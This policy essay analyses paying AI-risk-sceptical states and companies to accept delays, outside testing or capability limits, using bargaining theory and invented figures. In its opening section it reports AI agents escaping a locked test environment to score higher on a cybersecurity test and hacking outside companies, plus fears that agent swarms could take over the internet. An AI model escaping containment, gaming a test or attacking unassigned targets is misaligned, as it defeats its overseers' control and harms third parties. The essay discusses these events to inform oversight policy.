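# Paying states and companies that doubt AI risk to accept safety limits

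## Who would pay whom, and for what

Some governments and companies believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Others think the danger is small and see little reason to slow down, submit to outside tests or limit what new systems can do. If only the worried accept limits, the others remain free to carry on, so one option is for the worried to pay the others to accept limits too.

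A *side payment* is something of value given to a party so that it joins or keeps an agreement it would otherwise refuse. It can be money, computer chips, a tariff cut or access to a technology. Governments have used side payments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to keep forests standing and to talk other states out of nuclear weapons. For AI, the payer would be buying restraint, mostly from frontier developers (the companies and state projects that build systems at or near the highest capability yet reached) or from the governments with authority over them.

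A *risk optimist* is a state or company that thinks an AI catastrophe is so unlikely that it would not accept costly limits unless paid. A *risk pessimist* is a state, company or other body that thinks a catastrophe is likely enough that it would pay others to accept limits. The labels describe only views about the danger, so a risk pessimist may still expect great benefits from AI. Some of the people who express the most concern in public are building it.

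### The pacing debate of 2026

Slowing AI development went from a marginal idea to a central one in AI policy in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of speed, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted.

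A week later employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324 a few days later. The signers wanted the US government only to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, a request that people who think the time has not come can also support. OpenAI endorsed the statement too, and its text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

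Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing now. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the OpenAI break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles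 for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over AI development entirely, and pacing in general. Amodei still calls an outright stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get there first.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September essay, but others distrusted its source. In October 2025, well before the pacing essays, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered a post by Jack Clark of Anthropic by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported the accusation in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion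 piece in the Washington Examiner, compares it to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so onerous that generic drugs never reach the market. In August 2026, Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied, as Fortune (2026) recounts, that everything depends on what the regulation consists of, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, including itself.

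The charge that a company warns about AI out of self-interest cannot settle whether the danger is real, but it does affect who listens. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Risk optimists therefore have a reason to discount a warning from the market leader. An offer of payment is harder to dismiss, because the payer loses money if the warning is insincere. But that only holds when the payer gains nothing from the recipient holding back, and a leading developer that pays a rival to stand still has a great deal to gain.

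Governments have so far preferred gentler measures. On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

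Talks with China have produced an exchange of information. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both sides' announcements, which match closely. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The arrangement does not commit either side to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November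 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls open, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Why a developer does not slow down alone

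Many people inside the industry want the option of slowing down, but developers may still need to be paid to do it because they bear the cost of delay themselves. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in a June post by Willison (2026), writes that training a frontier model costs an enormous sum, and that the developer earns back much of it in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. The benefit of delay, a lower chance of disaster, goes to everyone, including competitors who did not wait.

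Some invented figures show how wide the gap can be. Suppose a year's delay costs a developer $10 billion and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The catastrophe would cost the world $50 trillion and the developer's owners $200 billion, their entire stake in the company. The delay is then worth 1% of $50 trillion, or $500 billion, to the world, but only 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, to the developer, which is a fifth of the delay's cost. So even a developer that fully accepts the danger has a financial reason not to delay.

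If the developer instead believes that the delay would cut the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, its own gain drops to $20 million. The gain to the whole world, by its estimate, drops to $5 billion, which is less than the $10 billion cost. Even a developer that cared about strangers as much as its shareholders would refuse, so appeals to public spirit that might work on the first developer would not work on this one.

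Disagreement about the danger also makes conditional promises less effective. Axios calls the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. People escape such dilemmas by promising to stop if the others stop. That works when each side wants the other to stop. A risk optimist might welcome a rival's pause for commercial reasons, but does not think the pause makes it any safer, so the promise offers it little more than an unchanged place in a slower race. So the pessimist has to offer something more. An argument that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase explains why some price can suit both sides even though they disagree about the danger.

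### Delay, testing and capabilities forgone

Restraint is a loose word, and a payer would need to know which kind it was buying.

Delay is the simplest thing to pay for. OpenAI, for example, paused training after the July break-in, without being paid to. A delay is worth something only if somebody uses the time well. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended), could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks that a pause in 2023, when the idea first circulated widely, would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. If that is right, the value of a month's delay depends on when it happens, and a payer who buys early may get very little for the money. A recipient can also stockpile chips and ideas during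 the pause and make up part of the lost ground afterwards.

Testing means that the recipient lets outsiders examine its systems. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the clearest example. People from an independent body such as METR, which assesses AI models, get access much like an employee's so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei likens them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place among a bank's staff. Testing may cost the recipient little revenue if the results are good, so it would worry more about exposed secrets and a bad result. A test prevents nothing by itself, so its value to the payer depends on what the recipient has agreed to do after a failure. A sensible payer would probably not pay for testing unless the recipient also made a promise about release.

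The remaining kind of limit is an agreement not to build a particular capability. The speed limits in Amodei's November principles suggest one example, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the whole job of building better AI systems. A developer that gives this up loses whatever the capability would have earned for as long as the promise lasts, and perhaps its leading position if another developer builds it anyway. Recipients would presumably ask the highest price for this kind of limit. Payers would also have the most trouble checking it, since counting a company's chips does not show how it uses them. As the phrase "speed limits" suggests, the line between this and delay is not sharp, because a long enough delay in building something amounts to not building it.

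### What makes a payment a side payment

Governments and AI companies already pay and pressure each other for many reasons, and most of this does not count as a side payment. A useful test for a side payment is what happens if the other party refuses.

Refusing a side payment leaves a party where it was, while defying a sanction leaves it worse off. American export controls on advanced chips resemble sanctions in that they deny China something, but they apply whatever China does about AI safety. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that Washington had announced new curbs around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. The distinction between side payments and sanctions is less clear when a government offers to lift a restriction in return for restraint. The offer is a side payment relative to the recipient's current position, but the recipient may well see it as the return of something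 that nobody should have taken.

A subsidy pays for an activity that the payer wants more of. A government that funds safety research gets more of it, but the company that receives the grant can keep racing with the rest of its budget. If the government makes the grant depend on a delay, it becomes a side payment. Donors give ordinary aid because the recipient needs it, whether or not the recipient signs an agreement about AI. In practice, donors have mixed motives, so the conditions attached to a payment are a better guide to its type than its name is.

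### Possible payers and recipients

Between states, the most important pair is the United States and China, although a group of worried smaller countries could in principle pay either. Neither government has a shortage of money that cash from the other would fix. Chips would be a more natural payment, since China wants them and the United States controls access to many of the best. But Amodei, a prominent advocate of international pacing, proposes to seek Chinese cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which would rule out the most obvious payment. His position is understandable, because chips help the recipient build the systems that the payer fears.

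A state could also pay a company to accept safety limits. It has less need to pay a domestic company, which it can regulate by law, although paying may be quicker if the government lacks the votes or fears a long court fight. A worried country with no frontier developers of its own cannot make law in California or Hangzhou, so payment may be one of its few ways to influence the companies there.

Companies might pay one another to accept safety limits. The leading company has the money and, if its warnings about AI risk are sincere, the motive. It also has the worst legal position, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back, and a payment makes such an agreement look worse. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination among developers are "legally challenging" and need government support.

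Philanthropists would not be suspected of paying a developer to wait in order to gain market share, because they don't compete with it. But Karpf reports that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and any foundation's funds are tiny by comparison. A foundation could plausibly pay for outside testing, but probably none could afford to buy a year's delay from a leading developer.

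The wealth of the recipients sets AI apart from most environmental deals. Those deals usually send money from richer countries to poorer ones, to cover costs that are modest for the payer but an obstacle for the recipient. In AI, the recipients that matter most may be the world's two largest economies and some of its most valuable companies. Voters who would accept a grant to help a poor country replace its refrigerants may object to one for a company whose founders are billionaires. Rich recipients also tend to want things that are hard to buy, such as a lead over a rival. And a developer could take payment for holding back one model and spend it on the data center for the next.

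Developers are reluctant to slow down largely because they fear others will overtake them, and that fear shrinks if the others slow down too. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. If so, a payer who can bring in several developers at once may be able to offer each much less than it would have asked for alone.

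## Why a deal is possible when the two sides disagree about the risk

Stopping a factory's smoke harms the factory, just as the smoke harms its neighbors, so someone has to choose which harm to allow. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) made this argument at a time when economists usually concluded that the factory's owner should be liable for the damage. If the law lets the factory run, the neighbors can still offer the owner money to stop, and the owner gains by accepting if the offer exceeds the profit from running.

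Economists generalized this reasoning into the Coase theorem. If people have clear rights and can bargain without cost, they will settle on whatever outcome is worth most to them jointly, and the initial rights affect only who pays whom. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, reports that Coase never meant to offer a theorem and used costless negotiation as a convenient fiction to expose an error in the standard theory. The theorem is therefore a poor forecast of what people will do, and is more useful as a checklist of the conditions for a *Coasean bargain*, a private deal in which those harmed by an activity and those who profit from it settle the matter by payment.

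For AI, the argument has five premises:

1. The developer may go ahead by default, because no law or treaty already stops it.
2. There is a surplus, meaning that restraint is worth more to the payer than it costs the recipient.
3. The two sides can discover each other's *reservation prices* (the most the payer would give and the least the recipient would accept), at least well enough to find a price in between.
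4. The parties who would benefit can act together to raise the money.
5. Each side can hold the other to the deal, which depends on checking what the recipient does.

The list does not include agreement about the danger. It resembles the conditions for the Coase theorem given in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016).

### Two states and a price

Suppose that state B has an advanced AI program and state A is worried about it. A believes that the program, if B carries on, adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost A $20 trillion. To prevent that, A would pay up to 5% of $20 trillion, or $1 trillion. B would lose $20 trillion in the catastrophe too, but it thinks the program adds only 0.1 points, which makes its expected loss $20 billion. It expects to earn $300 billion by going ahead. B therefore needs at least $280 billion to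 stop. (The figures are invented, and what a delay really costs is a separate question.)

Any price between $280 billion and $1 trillion leaves both better off by their own estimates, with $720 billion to divide between them. The general condition is short. Write *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> for the two beliefs about the added risk, *S* for the loss each side would suffer, and *G* for what B expects to earn. A will pay up to *p*<sub>A</sub>*S*, and B needs *G* − *p*<sub>B</sub>*S*, so a deal is possible whenever

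(*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>) × *S* > *G*.

Whether a deal is possible depends on the sum of the two sides' risk estimates, so strong worry on one side can make up for almost none on the other. In the example the estimates add up to 5.1%, which gives a combined expected loss of $1.02 trillion, compared with the $300 billion B would gain by continuing. Disagreement does not help, though. If B shared A's estimate, its own expected loss would be $1 trillion, and it would stop without being paid. B's optimism raises the smallest payment it would accept by $980 billion.

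That addition can prevent a deal. If B expects to earn $2 trillion, it needs $1.98 trillion to stop, but A will not pay more than $1 trillion, so B goes ahead. On A's belief this is no great loss, because the two states together face an expected loss of $2 trillion, the same as B's earnings. The outcome is worse if B expects to earn $1.5 trillion. B then asks for $1.48 trillion, still more than A will pay, although on A's belief stopping would leave the two states $500 billion better off overall. If B agreed with A about the danger, it would accept $500 billion to stop, and A would gladly pay. So side payments can work around a disagreement when the expected profits from AI are modest, but they stop working as those profits grow.

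The example also shows that, in theory, the legal starting point has little effect on whether B goes ahead. Suppose a treaty let A forbid B's program, so that B had to buy permission. B would offer up to $280 billion and A would want $1 trillion, so B would stop, as before, but without being paid. In the version with $2 trillion in earnings, B would buy permission and go ahead, also as before. The starting point does matter when the worried party is poor. A small country might refuse $100 billion for its consent but be unable to raise $10 billion to buy someone else's restraint, so the outcome would depend on whether the developer was free to proceed. Many people would also object that B has no right to demand money for not endangering others, which is part of the problem of extortion.

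Rights over AI development are also unsettled, but this matters less than one might think. Bar-Gill and Engel tested in an experiment whether bargaining needs well-defined rights, and found that property rights had a limited effect on efficiency. This is somewhat reassuring, although governments have much more to gain from contesting the rules than experimental subjects do.

### The hidden pessimist

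The calculation assumed that each side knows the other's numbers. Suppose instead that B tells A the program adds 0.1 points of risk but privately believes it adds 2. B's expected loss is then $400 billion, more than the $300 billion it would earn, so it would stop without payment. By posing as an optimist, B can collect at least $280 billion, and perhaps far more, for something it already wanted to do. Paying such a hidden pessimist has no *additionality*, meaning that all of the restraint would have happened anyway.

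Refusing to pay is risky for A because B may not be bluffing. If B is secretly worried about the risk, A gets the restraint for free. If B's doubt is sincere, A faces the full $1 trillion expected loss. Let *q* be the chance, in A's view, that B is hiding its worry. A's expected gain from buying at a price *P* is then (1 − *q*) × $1 trillion − *P*. At about $280 billion, the purchase is worthwhile unless A thinks there is more than a 72% chance that B would have stopped anyway. At $600 billion, that limit falls to 40%. So a payer who suspects some bluffing should still buy in this example, though it has a strong reason to keep the price low.

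Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes the same difficulty in deals between people with different moral views. In Ord's main example, Paul becomes a vegetarian, which matters to his friend Victoria, and in return she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, which matters to him. Victoria needs to trust that Paul is keeping to the diet, which Ord calls factual trust. She also needs to trust that he would not have given up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. This is harder to secure, because contract law cannot help and Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals, of perhaps a year, between friends or people of known character.

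Rival states could keep their contracts short, because B might be sincerely optimistic about the risk when it signs and change its mind six months later, after an incident like the OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026. Under a ten-year contract, A would then keep paying for restraint that B wanted anyway.

Competition makes hidden pessimists even harder to identify. A developer that fears AI but expects a rival to build the same system will see little point in stopping alone, so it carries on and looks just like an optimist from outside. Its decision to continue is therefore weak evidence of what it believes. Its response to rivals stopping would be better evidence, but nobody can observe that until they stop.

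### Why good deals fail when each side guesses

Sincere parties can also bargain so hard that they lose a deal that would benefit both. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, argued that the theorem is important only if efficient negotiation is likely, and that it becomes a tautology if one assumes that people negotiate efficiently. Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, gives the example of an apple grower who benefits when a neighbor keeps an extra hive of bees. The grower would gain nothing by offering a fee equal to the full benefit, so the grower offers somewhat less. If the hive costs the beekeeper more than the offer but less than the benefit, the beekeeper declines and both lose. When the beekeeper names the fee, the beekeeper may likewise ask for more than the benefit, and the grower declines.

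Better bargaining rules cannot fully remove this problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value for the object. Either may walk away, and no outsider adds money. They proved that if the two ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

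In their worked case, each side's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller with value *v* does best to ask for ⅔*v* + ¼, and a buyer with value *v* to offer ⅔*v* + 1/12. They therefore trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼, so about 44% of the worthwhile trades fail. Those are the trades with the least to gain, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total possible gains from trade. No other procedure does better on average in this case.

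If 1 stands for $1 trillion, then under these rules A, which would pay up to $1 trillion, offers $750 billion. B, which needs $280 billion, asks for about $437 billion, and they settle at about $593 billion. If B instead needed $800 billion, it would ask for $783 billion and the talks would fail, despite a surplus of $200 billion. The rules block a deal only when the two sides' valuations are close and the surplus is therefore small. They suit AI fairly well if the worried side is right about the size of the danger, since the surplus would then often be large.

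Several of the theorem's conditions may not hold for AI. One that almost certainly does is that the ranges of possible values for A and B overlap, because the expected profits from advanced AI are so uncertain. If everyone knew that restraint was worth at least $700 billion to A and that B would need at most $500 billion, A could simply offer $600 billion. The proof also assumes that the two values are independent, but both depend on how dangerous the program is, and B may know more about that. A low asking price from B would then suggest that B is worried, which gives A a reason to want the restraint more, but also that B might stop without being paid.

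Another assumption is that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich it is, which is doubtful when hundreds of billions of dollars change hands. Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and found that fully efficient trade becomes possible if the parties' preferences do not respond too strongly to what they privately know.

An outside subsidy would also work. In the worked case it would have to be at least one sixth (about $167 billion in the AI example), which is as large as the whole expected gain from trade. No obvious donor exists for that. A simpler approach is to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a fixed price. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. With the evenly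 spread values above, a standing offer of $500 billion would capture three quarters of the gains and leave no room for haggling.

Haggling over money can also delay a deal. Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, modeled two countries that each have private information and are negotiating a common policy. Side payments let the policy fit each country's circumstances better, but bargaining over them delays agreement. Harstad found conditions under which banning side payments would be more efficient. Delay is especially harmful in AI because B can keep building during negotiations, which makes the restraint A is trying to buy less valuable.

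A government can also appear reluctant without lying. Harstad (2008), in *Do Side Payments Help?*, finds that when side payments are possible, each government gains by appointing a negotiator who values the joint project less than it does, because a reluctant negotiator gets better terms. As a result, too few projects go ahead. A government that privately believes AI is dangerous could therefore send negotiators who sincerely doubt it. Harstad finds side payments harmful mainly when the parties are alike, and accepts that they may be necessary when one party would otherwise refuse to take part. A and B are very different, and B would refuse without payment, so a ban on side payments that might suit two similar countries would leave A without a deal.

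### Free-riding among payers

A catastrophe would also harm countries other than A, so many countries would benefit from B's restraint and any of them might pay. This can make the money harder to raise, even though there are more potential payers.

Suppose ten worried countries take A's place, each with $2 trillion at stake. B's restraint is worth $100 billion to each of them, again $1 trillion in all, and B will accept $280 billion. If all ten join, each pays $28 billion and gains $72 billion. But any one of them could stay out, let the other nine pay about $31 billion each, and gain the full $100 billion. Countries have this incentive to stay out until only three remain in the deal. Those three can just cover the price at about $93 billion each, and the deal fails if any of them leaves. Each of the three gains less than $7 billion, while the seven that stayed out gain $100 billion each.

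If joining costs each country $7 billion in diplomatic effort and political trouble at home, even those three have no reason to sign, and nobody buys restraint worth $720 billion more than its price. Dixit and Olson (1997) identified this kind of fragility in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* They argued that earlier work had overlooked what it means for an agreement to be voluntary. People first decide whether to take part, and only those who take part bargain. In their model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient outcome.

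The ten countries could announce that the deal will not take effect unless all of them sign. Every signature would then matter, but the threat is hard to believe, because each country knows that the other nine would still gain by going ahead without it.

Maskin proposes making holdouts pay. Where nobody can be shut out of a benefit, the government should give whoever provides it the right to collect the contract's fee from everyone who enjoys it, whether or not they signed. Maskin applies the same rule to those who reduce a harm. No international body has this power over states, although a government could use it at home by taxing its citizens and companies.

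Free riding is less of a problem when one payer has enough at stake to act alone. The original A, with $20 trillion to lose, would pay for B's restraint even if no one else contributed. A side payment for AI restraint is therefore more likely to come from a single great power, or a small group with one dominant member, than from a broad coalition of worried parties.

The parties also have to spend money on the talks before they know whether a deal exists. Anderlini and Felli (2001), in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem*, showed that such costs can prevent a negotiation from starting. If B expects A to push the price down to $280 billion, B expects to gain nothing from the talks and will not spend even $1 billion preparing for them. The parties cannot easily fix this by first negotiating over who pays the preparation costs, because that negotiation has preparation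 costs too.

### A second developer

Suppose there is another developer, C, just like B, and A pays only B. What A gets for its money depends on where the danger comes from. If each program independently carries a 5% risk, the combined risk is 9.75%. Stopping B cuts it to 5%, a reduction of 4.75 points, which is worth $950 billion to A. In that case, leaving C out of the deal hardly changes what A would pay B.

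But if the danger comes from anybody reaching a certain capability, C will reach it without B, and paying B won't prevent the danger. Economists call this *leakage*, meaning that the restrained activity moves to someone who wasn't paid. A would have to pay both developers at least $560 billion in total, which is still well below $1 trillion. With four such developers, the minimum would be $1.12 trillion, and the deal would no longer be worthwhile for A, even if both sides' beliefs stayed the same.

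The order of signing matters. Once A has paid C $280 billion, B's signature is worth the whole $1 trillion to A, because the first payment is wasted without it. B can hold out for nearly all of that, and A would then spend more in total than the restraint was worth to it. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, found a related temptation with club goods, which are shared benefits that the providers can withhold from outsiders. Some people profit by staying away while others provide the good and negotiating access afterwards, so the result can be inefficient even with clear rights and no transaction costs. A payer facing several developers would do better to offer one contract that takes effect only when all have signed. The last signer could still haggle, but A would not yet have spent anything.

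### Whether both sides are better off

A and B both expect to gain from the deal because they hold different beliefs about the risk, and those beliefs cannot both be right. Whether the deal is good for both beyond what each expects depends on how one interprets their disagreement. The table assumes a price of $600 billion and shows what each side gains, compared with B going ahead, for three possible values of the true added risk.

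| True added risk | A's gain | B's gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (A's belief) | $400 billion | $1,300 billion | $1,700 billion |
| 1% | −$400 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.1% (B's belief) | −$580 billion | $320 billion | −$260 billion |

If A is right, both gain, and B gains more than it expected because it escapes a danger it doubted. If B is right, A has paid $600 billion for a reduction in risk worth $20 billion to it. The two states together are $260 billion worse off, because B gave up $300 billion in profits and the lower risk is worth only $40 billion to them combined.

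In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) distinguish legitimate trades from bets. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can swap fruit without either being mistaken. If Ann thinks the price of oil will probably pass $100 and Bill thinks it probably won't, they can also make a deal that each expects to profit from, but no single belief about the oil price would make it attractive to both. Gilboa and colleagues propose that a trade should count as an improvement only if everyone involved wants it and they would all still want it under at least one shared belief.

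The deal between A and B passes because both gain on A's belief, and on any shared belief above 3%. Unlike the oil bet, which only moves money between Ann and Bill, this deal also stops B's program.

The deal fails a stricter test. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) require that every party gain according to each party's actual beliefs. In their example, Ann's father asks whether her trade with Bill is in good faith, because if she trusts her own forecast, she must think that Bill is making a mistake and that she is taking advantage of it. B is in Ann's position. If B is sincere, it believes that A is paying $600 billion for almost nothing, and takes the money anyway. A can make the deal in good faith, since it believes it is doing B an enormous favor.

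The milder test, which compares the deal with B going ahead, may also be too easy to pass here. If B put the risk anywhere above 1.5%, its own expected loss would exceed $300 billion and it would stop without being paid. So if both sides shared any estimate high enough to justify A in paying $600 billion, A would not have to pay at all. A has to pay only because B disagrees. That doesn't make the payment foolish, since A has to deal with B as it is, but A's gain depends entirely on its own estimate of the danger, while B comes out ahead in every row of the table.

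A government has to defend that estimate publicly. Gilboa and colleagues would be strictest with institutions that manage other people's money, such as a pension fund that adopts unusually favorable beliefs on its members' behalf. A government spending taxes on another state's restraint is in a similar position. If the deal costs $600 billion, it has to persuade its citizens that the risk exceeds 3%. At $280 billion, the threshold falls to 1.4%. Nobody can measure such a probability well, so a lower price gives the government more room for error. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, a later paper by Gilboa and Samuelson, argues that the criterion may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities, which probably describes most governments thinking about AI.

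Some of the disagreement about AI concerns values, and there the case for a deal is stronger. Suppose A and B both put the added risk at 0.5%, but A also cares about the generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing and so counts the loss as $200 trillion. A would pay up to $1 trillion. B, still counting $20 trillion, has an expected loss of $100 billion and needs $200 billion to stop. Both gain on the belief they share, as the fruit traders do, and neither has to be mistaken. Ord's moral trade covers such cases, including those in which one side pays the other and only the payer has a moral stake. Ord doubts that it matters whether moral disagreements are more like differences of belief or of desire, since both give people reason to trade, and points out that much stock market trading happens only because people disagree about future prices. Gilboa and colleagues would scrutinize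 trades based on such disagreements, and so would a finance minister whom a risk pessimist asked for $600 billion. The minister would be easier to persuade if the case did not depend on the other side being wrong about the facts.

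## How large the payment would have to be

In practice, the payer would have to estimate the recipient's losses from restraint, which the recipient would have a reason to overstate. These losses include lost or delayed revenue, a weaker competitive position, and, for a state that relies on the technology for its defense, reduced security. Together they make up the recipient's *incremental cost*, the extra cost of complying. The ozone treaty's fund also bases its grants on incremental cost. Money can replace nearly all of the lost revenue. It can partly compensate for a weaker competitive position, since shareholders may accept cash for a smaller chance of leading the market. It does little to offset the loss of security for a state that fears a rival's weapons.

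### Ninety days without growth

Suppose a company's annualized revenue (a month's sales times twelve) is $50 billion and triples each year. It would take in about $91 billion over the next twelve months. If it instead held revenue flat for 90 days and then resumed the same growth, it would take in $12 billion during the pause and $59 billion in the rest of the year, or $71 billion in all. The pause would cost it about $20 billion in revenue.

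Less than $2 billion of that loss falls within the 90 days. The rest comes afterward, because the company reaches every later level of sales 90 days late. If the tripling continued, the company would lose another $65 billion in the second year. If sales leveled off after two years, at $450 billion a year, the total loss would be about $99 billion. Over any period, the loss equals what the company would have earned in the last 90 days of that period without the pause, minus what it earned during the pause. The payment therefore depends mainly on how big the company would have become, which nobody knows when the two sides sign.

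A company that pauses may also spend less, so its lost profit may be smaller than its lost revenue. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on compute (chips, data centers and the power to run them) went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the hypothetical company spent $50 billion a year on compute, split the same way, 90 days of that non-customer spending would come to $9 billion, almost half the first-year loss. It could not save all of this, because some of the money goes to safety research and internal use, and leases continue during a pause. It might instead use the idle chips to serve paying customers and keep its revenue growing.

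The company's loss also depends on whether its rivals pause. If they do, customers who want a better model have nowhere else to go, and sales of existing models may keep growing. If rivals continue, the company may have a smaller share of the market when its pause ends. The table shows a hypothetical example of each case.

| What happens | First-year revenue | Loss | Annualized revenue at year's end |
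|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $91 billion | none | $150 billion |
| Rivals pause too: sales grow at a doubling rate for 90 days, then at a tripling rate | $83 billion | $8 billion | $136 billion |
| Sales stay flat for 90 days, then grow at a tripling rate | $71 billion | $20 billion | $114 billion |
| Rivals carry on: sales stay flat for 90 days, then grow at a doubling rate | $62 billion | $29 billion | $84 billion |

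The last column matters more than the loss in the first year. A company that ends the year at $84 billion instead of $150 billion has probably lost its place in the market, and the market may be very large. If the $30 trillion that Anthropic has mentioned to investors is an annual figure, and the market reaches only a tenth of that, each percentage point of market share would bring in $30 billion a year.

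### What customers would lose

Company accounts leave out the benefit to customers, who usually value a service at more than they pay for it. Gan measures the loss from caution as the services that customers give up. The setting, shared by four papers that Gan published in 2026, is a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so Gan also reports results for a 25% chance. The developer puts half its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

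In this model, a regulator can get more compute for safety by taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any models. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, about two months' worth, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case. Taking compute from capability research makes every later model arrive late, but gives safety knowledge more time to build up first. Once a developer devotes more than about 64% of its compute to capability research, a payer would get more safety per unit of lost service by paying for delay than by paying for safety work at customers' expense. The developer with the 73% figure seems to be past that point.

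*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the cost of a stricter package, which caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and allows no model to arrive more than a year late. The developer first puts all its compute into safety research. Then it follows the original development path, which takes a smaller share of its compute because the total has grown. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late needs one eighth of its compute for development research instead of one half. The most cautious version cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of five years of services. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's central estimate, a version that costs 4.1% is enough.

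Those percentages look small because compute grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes at the end. In the 13% version, customers receive nothing for the first two years. No company could survive that on its own cash, so a payer would have to provide most of the money early, before the restraint had produced much.

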